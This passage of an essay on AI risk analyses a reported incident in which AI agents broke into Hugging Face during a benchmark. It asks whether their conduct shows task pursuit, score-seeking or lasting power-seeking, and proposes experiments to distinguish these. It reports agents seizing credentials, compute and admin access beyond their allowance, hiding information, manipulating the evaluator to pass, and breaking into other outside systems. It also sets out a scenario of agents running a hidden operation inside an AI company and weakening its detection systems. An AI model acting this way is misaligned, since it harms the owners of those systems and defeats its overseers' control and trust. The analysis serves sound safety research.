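This record can be read as making the dispute about "goal" unimportant. Hugging Face suffered a break-in whether or not the agents wanted anything. The agents acquired credentials, computing resources and administrator access because these were useful, much as Omohundro and Bostrom said agents would, so on this reading the pursuit claim now has real instances. The argument for AI risk also needs no theory of wanting, because a description such as "trained hard to finish difficult tasks" can connect its premises.

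Cotra regards the attack as a major warning. She writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She imagines agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weakening the systems meant to detect it, and drawing in more capable models as the company builds them. She expects agents to be able to take the first step within about six months.

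The other reading, suggested by a commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their assigned task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. As this reading predicts, activity around Hugging Face fell once the break-in failed to produce anything useful about the scorer. But the drop is weak evidence because many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the same time.

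Cotra's scenario requires a purpose that outlasts the benchmark, which the July agents have not shown. She accepts that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or play a long game, though she thinks they easily could have if they had focused on fooling human investigators. So the first reading is right about the harm that has already happened, and that is enough to justify better containment. It doesn't establish the catastrophic pursuit claim, because how much power an agent seeks and whether it stops when the task ends depend on what it is pursuing.

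The second reading is less comforting than it sounds, because it treats a task and a score as the same thing. OpenAI asked the agents to break into particular programs by particular routes. When that was impossible, the agents went after a passing grade. A target that comes from the user's request disappears with the request. But a model that has learned in training to look for a grade may look for one in every task. It would then have a goal that carries over from one context to another, much as Christiano expected of systems that earn high reward in many situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded or rewarded, so OpenAI considers the possibility worth tracking.

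Overstepping isn't limited to one benchmark. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists OpenAI agents that broke into an Australian health insurance system and a German coding forum, among other places. But we can't tell from these incidents which of the explanations above is right, because the agents might have had the same aim each time or a different one for each task.

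### Observations that would separate the readings

Interrupting an agent and giving it a new task would show whether the old target persists. Three further experiments could distinguish a target that ends with the task from a general aim of scoring well, and both of these from a lasting aim of gaining access and resources:

| Experiment | The target is the user's task | The aim is to score well everywhere | The aim is lasting access and resources |
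| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the agent halfway through that it has already passed | It follows the instructions for the rest of the task | It puts in less effort | It keeps acquiring access |
| Give it ordinary work that nobody scores | It does what the user asked | It guesses what a scorer would want | It acquires access here too |
| Offer access that is useful only after the task ends, at some cost to the score | It declines | It declines | It accepts |

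The third experiment matters most for AI risk. The three hypotheses can all explain why an agent would seek access that helps with its present task, so more incidents like those of 2026 would not distinguish between them. If an agent repeatedly gave up part of its score for access it could use only in later, otherwise unrelated tasks, its behaviour would be hard to explain without a lasting goal. This evidence would be weaker if the agent recognised the test, or if the offer resembled a scene from a story, as the blackmail scenario did.

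The agents that risked their own tasks in July came closest to this, because they did so for a benefit that would arrive after their runs had ended. But the benefit was that other agents facing the same benchmark would learn about a scorer, so a habit of helping peers would explain the behavior as well as a lasting aim would.

Nobody outside OpenAI can run these experiments on the model that did most of the work in the attack. The company deactivated and encrypted it afterwards and restricted its own researchers' access. METR has called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produces them. The inquiry into the July attack covered the agents' reasoning, but its agreed scope excluded how training had led to their behaviour. OpenAI says it will look for the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems and will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model,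 so researchers may still be able to test a closely related model.
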